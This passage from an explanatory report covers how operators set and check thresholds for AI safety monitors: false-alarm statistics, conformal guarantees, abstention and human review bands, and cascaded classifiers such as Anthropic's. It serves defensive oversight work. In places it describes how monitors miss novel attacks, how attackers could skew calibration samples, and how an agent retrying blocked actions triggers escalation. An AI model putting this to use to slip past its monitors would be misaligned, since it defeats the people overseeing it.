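| Set for at most 1% false positives | 95.4% | 1.0% | 97.4% |
| Set for the highest F1 | 98.9% | 4.2% | 98.7% |

These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test cases were attacks, so false alarms hardly affected F1. If 1 case in 100 were an attack, the stricter threshold would have an F1 of about 65% and the looser one about 32%.

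### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose a monitor flags none of 3,000 benign cases. Its true false positive rate is probably above zero, but it can't be very high. If it were 0.1%, each case would have a 99.9% chance of passing, and the chance of all 3,000 passing would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The overseer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.1%. In general, for a test with no false alarms:

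cases needed = log(0.05) / log(1 − limit)

This gives 59 cases for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Dividing three by the limit gives a good approximation. A single false alarm among 3,000 cases raises the limit that the test supports from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

Test attacks are usually scarcer than harmless test cases, so detection rates are less certain than false-alarm rates. A monitor that catches 40 of 50 attacks has a measured detection rate of 80%, but the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 67% to 89%. If it catches 400 of 500, the interval is 76% to 83%. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many attacks. A vendor whose monitor catches 43 of 50 attacks hasn't shown that the monitor is better than one that catches 40.

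These calculations assume that the cases are independent. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail for AI agents on 192 harmless replies per model, but the replies came from only 24 request templates. Replies to the same template tend to be similar, so the study estimated the uncertainty by drawing whole templates at random 4,000 times and recalculating the false positive rate each time. With no false alarms, 192 independent cases would support an upper limit of 1.5% on the false positive rate. If all the replies to a template always got the same verdict, the 192 replies would count as only 24 cases and support a limit of 12%.

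An acceptable overall error rate can also hide a very high rate for one kind of entry. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, studied attacks that change what an AI agent enters when it uses a tool, such as the recipient of a payment. In one test, the harmful changes that a monitor let through could make up at most 10% of all entries. They made up 2.9%, but they included every attacked entry that determined where an action went.

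The remedy is to set a separate limit for each type of entry, which requires enough examples of each. With n examples, Rahman and colleagues' method can't guarantee a rate below 1/(n + 1). They had at most 22 examples of passwords and other credentials for setting a threshold, so they couldn't guarantee a rate below 4%.

### Choosing a threshold and testing it

An operator who chooses a threshold and tests it on the same cases will tend to overstate its performance. Suppose an operator tries 20 prompts for a guard on the same 50 attacks, and each prompt has a true detection rate of 80%. If the prompts make their mistakes independently, the highest-scoring one will typically catch about 45 of the 50. The operator will then report 90%, but the rate on new attacks will be 80%.

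Choosing among thresholds has a smaller effect, because neighbouring thresholds flag nearly the same cases. The 1.0% in *Gate AI* seems to come from the same cases that the vendor used to set the threshold. If so, the vendor chose the threshold to meet that target, which biases the figure as an estimate for new cases. The bias is probably small, because there were thousands of benign cases.

Separate data doesn't help if the rule for choosing the threshold is faulty. *ConformalGuard* describes a filter for unwanted email that used probabilities stated by Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers used one set of emails to choose a threshold meant to keep the false positive rate at or below 1%, but the filter flagged 4.0% of the legitimate emails in another set. The first set contained 1,705 legitimate emails, too many for chance to explain the gap. Ties are a more likely cause, because Claude gave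 only 11 different scores.

The researchers used a method called conformal calibration, which takes ties into account, to set a stricter threshold from 2,000 other legitimate emails. It flagged 0.8% of the legitimate test emails, while detection fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, the false positive rate fell from 1.5% to 0.1%, but detection fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, which the researchers considered too low to use.

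### Repeated checks in one conversation

Before setting a threshold, the operator has to decide what counts as one case. False alarms add up when a monitor checks a conversation after every reply, as they did in the agent session with 300 checks. If each check has a false positive rate of 5% and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation with n checks is:

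1 − 0.95^n

If each check has a 5% false positive rate and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in a conversation is 23% for five checks, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. To keep that chance at 5% for a conversation with twenty checks, each check would need a false positive rate of about 0.26%.

Real checks aren't independent, since each one rereads most of the same text. Gao points out that unless the operator knows how the checks are related, the rate for ten checks could be anywhere from 5%, if they all fail on the same conversations, to 50%, if no two fail on the same conversation. An overseer can't work out the rate per conversation from the rate per check, so the operator has to measure it on whole conversations.

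The choice of what counts as one case also affects detection. When Gao counted each attempt by an agent as a case, a monitor that read only the visible text detected 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. When ten attempts at the same task counted as one case, it detected 2 of 38. The two groups contain different cases and both are small, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But a threshold set to avoid false alarms across ten harmless attempts will usually be higher than one set to avoid a false alarm on a single attempt.

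### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, choose a threshold that limits false alarms over whole conversations. In one experiment, Llama Guard rereads the conversation after each turn, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the probability of "safe" drops below a threshold. For a score that rises with suspicion, the procedure is:

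1. Collect safe conversations that resemble future traffic and that nobody used to train the guard or choose its prompt.
2. Score each conversation after every turn and keep only its highest score.
3. Decide what share of safe conversations the monitor may flag, such as 5%.
4. Find the largest number k for which (k + 1) / (n + 1) is at most 5%, where n is the number of conversations.
5. Sort the highest scores and set the threshold just above the one in place k + 1, so that it flags at most k conversations. Then freeze the monitor and its threshold.

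With 200 conversations, k is 9, because 10/201 is 4.98%. The threshold goes just above the tenth-highest score. If the next safe conversation comes from the same source as the 200, it is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in a combined ranking. It sets off the alarm only if it ranks in the top ten, and the chance of that is 10/201.

This guarantee holds on average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. For the sample the operator did draw, there can be about a 45% chance that the true rate is above 5%. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which keeps the rate within the limit for, say, 95% of possible samples. With 200 conversations, an exact calculation then allows only four false alarms instead of nine.

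The table shows how many false alarms the sample may contain when the limit is 1%. The last column uses the exact calculation that Gao applies. Schirmer and colleagues use a more general formula, which is somewhat more cautious.

| Safe conversations | Allowed for a guarantee on average | Allowed for a guarantee with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | No threshold qualifies |
| 299 | 2 | 0 |
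| 1,000 | 9 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 83 |

An overseer should ask about sample size even when a monitor has no false alarms. One of Gao's tests had only 23 benign cases, but a 10% limit on false positives required at least 29. No threshold qualified, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Its false positive rate of zero would look perfect in a table that left out the detection rate, which was also zero.

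In the experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, both versions of the procedure kept false alarms within their limits, but detection depended on the guard. A guard trained on similar data caught nearly all the harmful replies in one test set, while Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in another. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so even a guard that gave random scores would satisfy it.

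An operator can instead apply the procedure to unsafe conversations and limit the share that the monitor misses. The procedure then doesn't guarantee any limit on the false positive rate. When Schirmer and colleagues set low limits on missed errors in solutions to mathematics problems, the monitor raised many false alarms.

### Certificates without a separate test set

All these methods need labelled cases that the operator hasn't used for training. Lamb and colleagues offer an alternative for model judges, including guard models. They use PAC-Bayes, a branch of statistics, to certify a limit on a guard's error from its training data. The idea is that a guard that changed very little during fine-tuning can't have memorised many training cases, so its training results should carry over to new ones.

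They measure the change by the number of bits needed to describe it after compression. A simpler formula of the same kind shows why this number matters. With 95% confidence:

true error ≤ training error + √((0.69 × bits + 3) / (2 × training cases))

The smallest change that Lamb and colleagues make to Llama Guard 3 takes about 80 bits. For that change, the formula adds 19 percentage points to the training error with 792 training cases and one point with 300,567. LoRA, the usual method of fine-tuning a guard with little compute, produces changes of at least 800,000 bits. For changes that large, the formula adds 96 points even with 300,567 cases, which makes the limit useless.

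Their own formula is tighter. The table shows the range of results for five guards from the Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard families.

| Dataset | Training cases | Error on test cases | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14–20% | 36–40% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13–20% | 26–31% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 14–28% | 18–32% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16–21% | 17–23% |

The limits are close to the measured errors for BeaverTails and about twice the measured errors for Egida, a collection of jailbreak attempts. Keeping the change small also reduces accuracy. On BeaverTails, guards with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning made errors on only 14% to 15% of test cases, but had no useful certificate.

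An overseer can learn little about a threshold from a limit on the overall error. If half the cases are harmful, a guard with an error of 17% could miss 34% of attacks and flag no benign cases, or it could catch every attack and flag 34% of benign cases. In live traffic with one attack per 100,000 requests, a monitor that never flagged anything would have an error of 0.001%.

Lamb and colleagues also certify the Brier score, which measures how accurate the scores themselves are. The certified limits for Egida are 0.31 to 0.34, worse than the 0.25 a monitor would get by always answering 0.5.

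Certificates of this kind are most useful when labelled data is so scarce that the developer needs all of it for training. When Lamb and colleagues held out about 10% of the two smaller datasets, an ordinary test on the held-out cases gave tighter limits than the certificates. An overseer who wants to check a threshold should therefore ask for fresh test cases, and can also use them to measure the two error rates separately.

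### When future cases differ from the sample

Every guarantee described here assumes that future cases come from the same source as the sample. Gao's test with AI agents shows how far false positive rates can exceed the guaranteed limit when that assumption fails. Two of the monitors had thresholds that, with 95% confidence, should have kept false positives within 10%, but they flagged 14 and 15 of the 75 harmless test cases (19% and 20%). If the test cases had come from the same source as the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been only about 0.2%.

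*ConformalGuard* tested a milder change by setting thresholds on one collection of legitimate emails and applying them to another. The target false positive rate was 1%, and the actual rate was 2.1% for a small model trained for the task, 1.7% for GPT-4o, and below 1% for Claude.

Small changes in traffic matter most when the limit on false positives is strict. If 1% of benign traffic switched to a new file format that the monitor always flags, a false positive rate of 0.1% would rise to about 1.1%.

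Benign traffic usually changes slowly enough that the operator can keep up by drawing a new random sample of requests every week. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, a sample of 10,000 will usually contain none, so the sample needs little labelling.

An overseer with access to the logs can do an even simpler check by comparing the share of all traffic that the monitor flags with the promised false positive rate. The flagged share can exceed the true false positive rate by at most the base rate of attacks, here 0.001 percentage points. If the operator promises a false positive rate of 0.1% and the monitor flags 0.5% of all requests, either the promise is wrong or attacks have become far more common.

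This check can still fail. A product launch can suddenly change benign traffic, and *ConformalGuard* warns that attackers could tamper with the sample. An attacker who sent many harmless but suspicious-looking messages could raise the highest benign scores, which would raise the next threshold.

An operator cannot draw a random sample of future attacks. Attackers have a reason to avoid the kinds of attack that a monitor is known to catch, and counting flags does not reveal the attacks it misses. If the operator uses the procedure by Schirmer and colleagues to limit missed attacks, the limit applies only to attacks like those in the sample used in the procedure. New kinds of attack can lower the detection rate without changing the false positive rate.

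An overseer can rely more on a promised false positive rate than on a promised detection rate. A recent false positive rate is a reasonable forecast, while a detection rate is closer to a record of how the monitor did against certain attacks on a certain date. The detection rate is more informative if the operator reports it separately for each type of attack and includes attempts by people who were trying to beat this particular monitor.

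### What a published operating point should state

Gao lists eight things that a claim about an alarm should specify, including what the monitor is supposed to predict, what counts as one case, how the operator set the threshold and what the alarms cost. The invented example below covers the main points for a guard with a single threshold.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Monitor version | Guard 3.2 with prompt 14, no reasoning |
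| Threshold | Flags at log-odds of 4.89 or more (a score of 0.993) |
| What counts as a case | One conversation, checked after every reply |
| False positive rate | 8 of 10,000, or 0.08% (95% interval 0.03% to 0.16%) |
| Detection rate | 400 of 500, or 80% (95% interval 76% to 83%) |
| Benign data | Random sample of live conversations, 1 to 14 November 2026, English only |
| Attack data | 300 published jailbreaks and 200 new attacks by testers who could query the monitor |
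| Choice of threshold | Set on 10,000 other benign conversations from October 2026 |
| Date of test | 20 November 2026 |

The counts let an overseer recalculate the intervals, and the description of the data shows what the rates may not cover, such as conversations in Yoruba. The statement expires when the guard or its prompt changes. An operator who worries that the exact threshold would help attackers could give it to an auditor and publish everything else.

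## When should a monitor abstain, and who decides then?

A monitor with a single threshold must flag a case or let it through, however weak its evidence. A monitor that can abstain may instead decline to give a verdict, so that the case goes to a person, another model or a safe default. The engineer C. K. Chow introduced this idea, known as the reject option, in 1957 so that machines reading printed characters could reject an unclear character rather than guess.

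In 1970 Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two classes whose errors carry the same penalty. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the classifier should reject a case when the probability of the positive class lies between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it rejects everything between 0.2 and 0.8. A monitor's false alarms and misses rarely carry the same penalty, so its rejection range will differ.

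### The review band

Suppose a reviewer is available and never makes a mistake. p is the probability of harm, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, as in the cost rule for a single threshold. C_R is the cost of a review, including the reviewer's time and the user's wait.

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | p × C_FN |
| Block | (1 − p) × C_FP |
| Review | C_R |

Reviewing has a lower expected loss than allowing when p is above C_R / C_FN, and a lower expected loss than blocking when p is below 1 − C_R / C_FP. If the loss is 1,000 for a miss (C_FN), 1 for a false alarm (C_FP) and 0.2 for a review (C_R), the limits are 0.2 / 1,000 = 0.0002 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The monitor should allow everything below 0.0002, block everything above 0.8 and send the rest to the reviewer. Even a request with a 70% chance of being harmful is worth reviewing, because blocking it has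 an expected loss of 0.3, compared with 0.2 for a review.

For the monitor with the two bell curves, the review band cuts the total cost from about 28,000 to about 16,500, including the cost of the reviews. Among ten million requests, 100 of them attacks, the best single threshold misses about 20 attacks and blocks about 8,100 benign requests. With the review band, the monitor blocks 11 attacks outright and sends about 30,000 requests to reviewers, who find another 78. The remaining 11 attacks go undetected.

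### Too few reviewers

If the reviewers have time for only 10,000 of those 30,000 requests, they should take the ones where a review reduces expected loss the most. A review replaces whichever of the other two actions has the lower expected loss, so its value is the smaller of p × C_FN and (1 − p) × C_FP. This value peaks at a probability of about 0.001, where both products are close to 1, and is half as large at probabilities of 0.5 and 0.0005.

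The operator should therefore narrow the band from both ends towards 0.001, which is also where the single threshold would go. The operator can, for example, raise C_R in the formulas until the band holds no more cases than the reviewers can handle. If they can handle 10,000 reviews, the band runs from about 0.0008 to 0.2.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) works out the same problem when the only goal is accuracy. The value of a review is then the smaller of p and 1 − p, so a limited number of reviews should go to the cases with p nearest 0.5. Muric and Minton point out that this doesn't hold for other goals, such as a high F1. Their analysis also assumes calibrated probabilities and a perfect reviewer.

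### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers miss some attacks and block some benign requests. If a reviewer catches a share d of the attacks and blocks a share f of the benign requests, the limits become:

lower limit = (C_R + f × C_FP) / (d × C_FN + f × C_FP)

upper limit = ((1 − f) × C_FP − C_R) / ((1 − d) × C_FN + (1 − f) × C_FP)

The table uses the same costs as before.

| Attacks the reviewer catches | Benign requests the reviewer blocks | Review band |
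|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.0002 to 0.8 |
| 99% | 5% | 0.00025 to 0.07 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.0003 to 0.007 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.0005 to 0.0015 |
| Under 25% | 5% | None |

The top of the band falls steeply because a reviewer can wrongly clear an attack that the monitor would have blocked. Suppose a request has a 10% chance of being harmful and the reviewer misses 10% of attacks. The expected loss is about 10 from missed attacks if the request goes to review, and 0.9 if the monitor blocks it. An operator who expects a missed attack to be very harmful should therefore let the monitor block strongly suspicious requests without human review.

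People can be much worse reviewers than assumed in the table. Anthropic studied how well people check commands proposed by a coding agent. According to a report by Hyrax, the testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier stopped 89%. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat however long the session lasted, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

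At the costs in the table, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of attacks isn't worth consulting. Trained reviewers who see fewer cases would probably do better than people who want to get on with their programming. But they face the same difficulty, because only about one in 380 requests in the bell-curve example's band is an attack.

*READY or Not* (2026) argues that human review is part of the system and has to be included when the system is tested. One way to measure the reviewer's accuracy is to slip known attacks and known benign requests into the queue and count the mistakes. The results supply d and f for the formulas.

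### Coverage and the errors that remain

Coverage is the share of cases on which the monitor gives a verdict itself. The term comes from selective prediction, the study of systems that answer only some of the questions they receive. El-Yaniv and Wiener formalised selective prediction in 2010 by splitting such a system into two functions, one that makes predictions and one that selects which to release. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) recounts that Geifman and El-Yaniv extended the idea to deep neural networks in 2017, using the probability of the most likely label as the measure of confidence.

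*GLiDE* (2026) gives the two standard measures for a system that accepts only verdicts above a certain confidence:

coverage = accepted verdicts / all cases

selective risk = wrong accepted verdicts / accepted verdicts

With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor misclassifies three of the ten requests from the start. Its confidence is the score when the verdict is "unsafe" and one minus the score when the verdict is "safe".

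| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Wrong verdicts | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| 0.65 | 80% | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |
| 0.85 | 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.92 | 40% | 0 of 4 | 0% |

A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible cut-off. Abstaining more often usually lowers the risk, but here the risk rises again at 50% coverage. The monitor's verdict on the attack that scored 0.10 is wrong but confident, so the monitor still gives that verdict while abstaining on several cases it had judged correctly.

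In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) drew such curves for three real guards: Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard. They treated each guard as a black box that returns only a verdict, and trained a separate model to predict whether the verdict was right. The data came from 13 collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to hijack AI agents and harmless text. To imitate unlabelled traffic, they tested the separate model on each collection after training it on the other 12.

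Without abstention, the guards were wrong on 33% to 44% of cases. With the best predictor for each guard, the system could bring the error rate down to 10% by keeping 24% to 36% of verdicts and abstaining on the rest. At an error rate of 15%, it kept 38% to 52%. Faulkner and colleagues chose the cut-offs for these figures using the test results, so an operator who fixed a cut-off in advance could do worse.

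The predictor's probabilities were unreliable, with a calibration error of at least 20 percentage points for every guard, but they were still useful for ranking verdicts. Faulkner and colleagues advise operators to choose a cut-off from measured risk and coverage instead of taking the probabilities literally.

Selective risk, like any overall error rate, is a poor measure of a monitor when attacks are rare, so an operator should separately count the missed attacks and false alarms among the accepted verdicts.

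### Why a score near 0.5 is a poor sign of doubt

The scores that call for review are usually not close to 0.5, because they depend on the base rate and on the losses from errors and reviews. Suppose half the cases in a test set are harmful, the score matches the frequencies in that set, and one live request in 100,000 is an attack. The review band, which covers probabilities of harm from 0.0002 to 0.8, then corresponds to scores from about 0.95 to 0.9999975. A live request that scores 0.5 has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, so the monitor should allow it without a review. An operator who reviewed scores from 0.4 to 0.6 would use all the available review time on requests that the monitor should allow.

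A well-placed abstention band doesn't help with confident mistakes on unfamiliar input, such as the records of AI agents. Pham and colleagues found that a small Qwen3Guard was badly calibrated on those records. A guard that has never seen a certain file format may give an attack in that format a score of 0.001, which no reasonable band would include.

Chow's rule assumes the probability estimates are right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates contain large errors. Fumera and colleagues addressed this by setting a separate reject threshold for each class.

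The operator can also choose thresholds without the probabilities, by scoring labelled cases, trying pairs of thresholds and picking the pair with the lowest total cost. This amounts to choosing two points on the ROC curve. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) reports that this method is equivalent to Chow's rule in theory and has done better on real data. The method needs cost figures and labelled cases like those the monitor will score in use.

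### Disagreement as a sign of doubt

If the score is a poor guide, the operator can look for other signs of uncertainty. A low total probability on the label tokens suggests that the guard may write something other than a verdict, but it has not been shown to predict individual mistakes.

Disagreement between prompts is a better sign that a monitor should abstain, since the models that Weng and colleagues tested were wrong most often on inputs whose scores changed most with the wording of the prompt. An operator could score each request with three wordings of the policy and review it if the scores fall on both sides of the threshold. This triples the computation for each check, unless the extra wordings are used only on requests that already look slightly suspicious.

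Disagreement between different models can reveal mistakes that one model makes under every wording. It helps most when the models fail on different cases. Two guards trained on the same data may give the same wrong verdict, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the verdict is right.

### A trained middle label

A developer can also train the guard to give doubtful cases a separate label, such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial". *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode that counts this label as unsafe and a loose mode that counts it as safe. An operator could also use the label as a ready-made abstention band and send these cases to review.

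The band can be very wide. On one group of tests in the report, the largest Qwen3Guard scored 12 to 45 F1 points higher in strict mode than in loose mode, which means many harmful cases must have received the middle label. Figures from the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues imply that Qwen3Guard called about 37% of harmful texts and 39% of benign ones "controversial". No team of reviewers could handle that share of a popular chatbot's traffic, and the label barely distinguished harmful texts from benign ones.

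The label is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the platform's policy. It doesn't mean that the guard is uncertain, since a guard can be quite certain that a text is of this kind. A reviewer may then need a clearer policy more than a second look at the text.

*GLiDE* distinguishes an "I don't know" that a model learns to choose from a cut-off that the operator applies afterwards. The operator can change the cut-off at any time, but changing when the model chooses "I don't know" requires more training. An operator can use both by accepting "I don't know" when the model chooses it and abstaining on any other answer with low confidence. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the model learns a "TBD" label from ambiguous examples and the operator chooses the operating point with a threshold.

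It is unclear whether training a model to abstain improves its decisions about when to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent advantage of such training comes largely from better answers rather than more accurate abstention. If this also holds for guards, a developer could train the best possible two-label guard and add the abstention band afterwards.

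### Limits on the errors a monitor keeps

Several recent systems choose their cut-offs so that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a target. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies this method to a language model that judges whether an answer to a factual question is correct. The judge writes "True" or "False", and its uncertainty comes from the probabilities of these two tokens.

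1. If the judge's uncertainty is below a cut-off, the system accepts the verdict.
2. Otherwise, the system searches the web, gives the judge the top three results and asks again.
3. If the new uncertainty is below another cut-off, the system accepts the new verdict.
4. If it is still too high, the system abstains.

The researchers set the two cut-offs by trying many pairs on labelled questions. For each pair, they computed a 95% upper limit on the error rate among accepted verdicts, then chose the pair with the highest coverage among those whose limit met the target. The guarantee strictly covers only a pair fixed in advance. Searching many pairs on the same data weakens it, so they also report a more cautious version that corrects for the search.

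Badshah and colleagues tested four judges on four sets of questions, with answers from two models. The average error rate stayed at or below the target in every combination. The web search greatly increased coverage. At a target error rate of 20%, for example, one judge's coverage rose from 7% to 82% on one set of questions. Coverage was much lower with a stricter target, and at 5% no judge covered more than 21% of cases.

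A monitor could use the same idea by looking up more information, such as earlier messages from the same account, before it refers a case to a person. However, the uncertainty measure in this study is highest when "True" and "False" are equally likely, so it has the same weakness as a band around 0.5 when one kind of error is worse than the other.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, propose a simpler rule with a single cut-off on uncertainty. The model answers each question ten times, and its uncertainty is measured by how much the answers differ in meaning. The rule computes an upper confidence limit on the error rate at each possible cut-off, then picks the cut-off that accepts the most answers while keeping that limit within the target error rate. If no cut-off does so, the rule reports that the target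 is unattainable.

This last outcome is useful because the operator learns that no cut-off can make the model meet the target. On a set of trivia questions with a target of 10%, the rule let a model with 14 billion parameters answer nearly every question and one with three billion answer 52%. With a 5% target, the larger model answered 62%. For an older model, Vicuna-7B, the rule found no cut-off in 99 of 100 trials.

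Dong and Shinnou prove that, with 95% confidence, the rule either returns a cut-off that meets the target error rate or returns none. The proof requires a fixed list of cut-offs and a correction for their number, but the version they tested tries every score in the sample and omits the correction. They justify this with a method that tests cut-offs in a fixed order, but that method normally stops at the first failure, while their algorithm continues. In one test with a 5% target, the rule found a cut-off in only 14 of 100 trials, and the error rate in those trials averaged 5.5%. An operator has reason to be suspicious of a cut-off that only just passes.

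Both studies tested question answering, so they don't show how much traffic a safety monitor could judge without abstaining. They also limit only the overall error rate. A monitor would need separate limits for missed attacks and false alarms, and enough example attacks to calculate them.

*BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) tested a review band on safety prompts, but without any guarantee. Its monitor screens requests in Bangla, including text in Latin letters, mixtures with English and regional dialects. The monitor is a simple statistical classifier based on letter and word patterns, not a language model. It assigns probabilities to three labels: "unsafe", "safe" and "safe-sensitive", which covers harmless requests on delicate subjects.

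The monitor refuses a request if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it marks the request for review if no label has a probability above 0.55, and allows it if one does. Hassan and Hossain chose these thresholds on 348 prompts to balance missed attacks against false alarms. The review rule applies even when the only doubt is which harmless label fits, as in a request with 0.50 for "safe", 0.45 for "safe-sensitive" and 0.05 for "unsafe".

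On 354 test prompts, the monitor cut the share of harmful requests that got past the safeguards of three chatbots from 94–100% to 6%. But requests marked for review received a standard refusal or a request for clarification, with no human review, so review, the middle action, worked much like a block. With the monitor in place, the chatbots turned away 39% to 44% of harmless requests overall, and up to 73% of those in dialect. The classifier's own false positive rate was 20%, so requests marked for review probably accounted for many of the other refusals.

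### Passing a case to a stronger monitor

A cascade is a chain of monitors in which a cheap one screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. Passing a case on is a kind of abstention in which a machine does the review. Machine review costs far less than human review, so the abstention band can be much wider. If a review cost 0.001 instead of 0.2 and the stronger monitor made no mistakes, the band would run from 0.000001 to 0.999. The bell-curve monitor would then pass on about 8% of its traffic, including about 99% of the attacks, and would block almost nothing itself.

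Anthropic built a cascade of this kind to stop people from using Claude to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the final design began with one classifier that reads the reply together with the user's request. This classifier was more robust than Anthropic's older pair, which read the two separately, but used 50% more compute.

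Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that saves computation by putting a smaller classifier in front of the main one. The smaller classifier uses about a third as much computation. Anthropic set the main classifier's threshold so that on its own it would flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT. They set the smaller classifier's threshold low enough to pass the vast majority of known attacks to the main classifier, which then received about 10% of traffic. When the smaller classifier flags a conversation, the system "escalates it to a manager", whereas the old system might have refused a harmless request.

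This version used 5.4 times less computing than the single classifier. A newer, more efficient main classifier accounted for a factor of three, so adding the small one accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.8. The small classifier used about 77% of the remaining computing because it had to read everything, so the obvious next step was to reduce the computing needed for screening.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, which costs almost nothing because Claude computes the activations anyway while writing its reply. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines the two results:

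final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

The final logit depends on both scores, so the classifier's score doesn't simply replace the probe's. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier −1, the final logit is 1.2. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier −3, it is −0.8. Combining them works well because they tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores had with each other.

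They compare four systems, with the computing cost of the older pair set to 100.

| System | Computing cost | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then main classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single classifier and adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the chatbot. Anthropic measured the system's flag rate on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026.

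Anthropic's announcement compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for the first system of this kind, a fall of 87%. Most of that fall didn't come from the cascade, since the 0.38% is from an earlier paper and the older pair in the table already flagged only 0.073%. The final version also flags slightly more than the version with two classifiers. The cascade's clearest benefit is that it uses less computing, which makes it practical to check every conversation.

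The table also shows how far a test sample can differ from live traffic. The single classifier's threshold was set to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but it flagged only 0.038% of production traffic. An operator who wanted to flag exactly 0.1% of production traffic would have to set the threshold using live conversations.

Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts to break the final system, or 0.005 per thousand attempts. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older pair, or 0.019 per thousand. The lower rate is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of improvement because it rests on one event. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the final system would run from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the older rate.

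A cascade can only catch the attacks that its low-compute first monitor escalates. If the probe escalates 98% of attacks and the combined score flags 90% of those, the system catches about 88%. Improving the classifier can't recover the 2% that the probe doesn't escalate, so the escalation threshold needs its own regular check against new attacks.

Anthropic uses another cascade in Claude Code, in place of a person who approves the agent's actions. According to Anthropic, a language model first gives a one-token verdict and writes out its reasoning only if the verdict is to block. This saves tokens on ordinary actions. It also keeps overconfident reasoning from raising the false positive rate above that of the one-token check, because the system can't block an action that this check has cleared.

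### When no reviewer is free

Even a cascade can leave some cases undecided, so an operator needs a default for those that nobody has time to review. The table compares several defaults on the 30,000 requests in the band from the bell-curve example, 78 of which are attacks. The losses from waiting and from using the weaker model are invented for illustration.

| Default | Assumed cost | Total cost |
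|---|---|---|
| Review at once | 0.2 per request | 6,000 |
| Delay until a reviewer is free | 0.5 per request, including the wait | 15,000 |
| Answer with a weaker model | 0.1 per benign request, 10 per attack | 3,800 |
| Allow below 0.001 and block above | 1 per false alarm, 1,000 per miss | 17,000 |
| Block everything | 1 per false alarm | 30,000 |
| Allow everything | 1,000 per miss | 78,000 |

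Allowing everything is the worst choice here, though it is what happens if a system stops making decisions when the review queue is full. Blocking everything is better, and returning to the single threshold at 0.001 is better still. Any system with a review band should keep such a threshold ready.

Using a weaker model can even lead to a lower total loss than using a perfect reviewer, which supports Anthropic's choice of this default for Fable 5. The result depends on how much the weaker model helps an attacker. If it made a tenth of the harm possible, each attack would add a loss of 100, and the total would rise to about 11,000. This default becomes less safe as weaker models improve, so the operator has to reconsider it with each new release.

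Delay suits actions that can wait, such as a large payment or a change to a database. Reviewers can catch up after a short rush, but if there are too few of them for the usual volume, the queue keeps growing. If 120 cases arrive every hour and the reviewers handle 100, the queue holds 160 cases after eight hours, and a new case waits more than an hour and a half.

Who should decide depends on whom the monitor is meant to guard against. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, an agent that keeps trying blocked actions eventually triggers a request for the user's permission. That makes sense when the danger is an agent that misunderstands its task, because the user knows what the task was. Asking the user would not work for a monitor that looks for dangerous requests from users, because an attacker would say yes.

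### Attackers and the review queue

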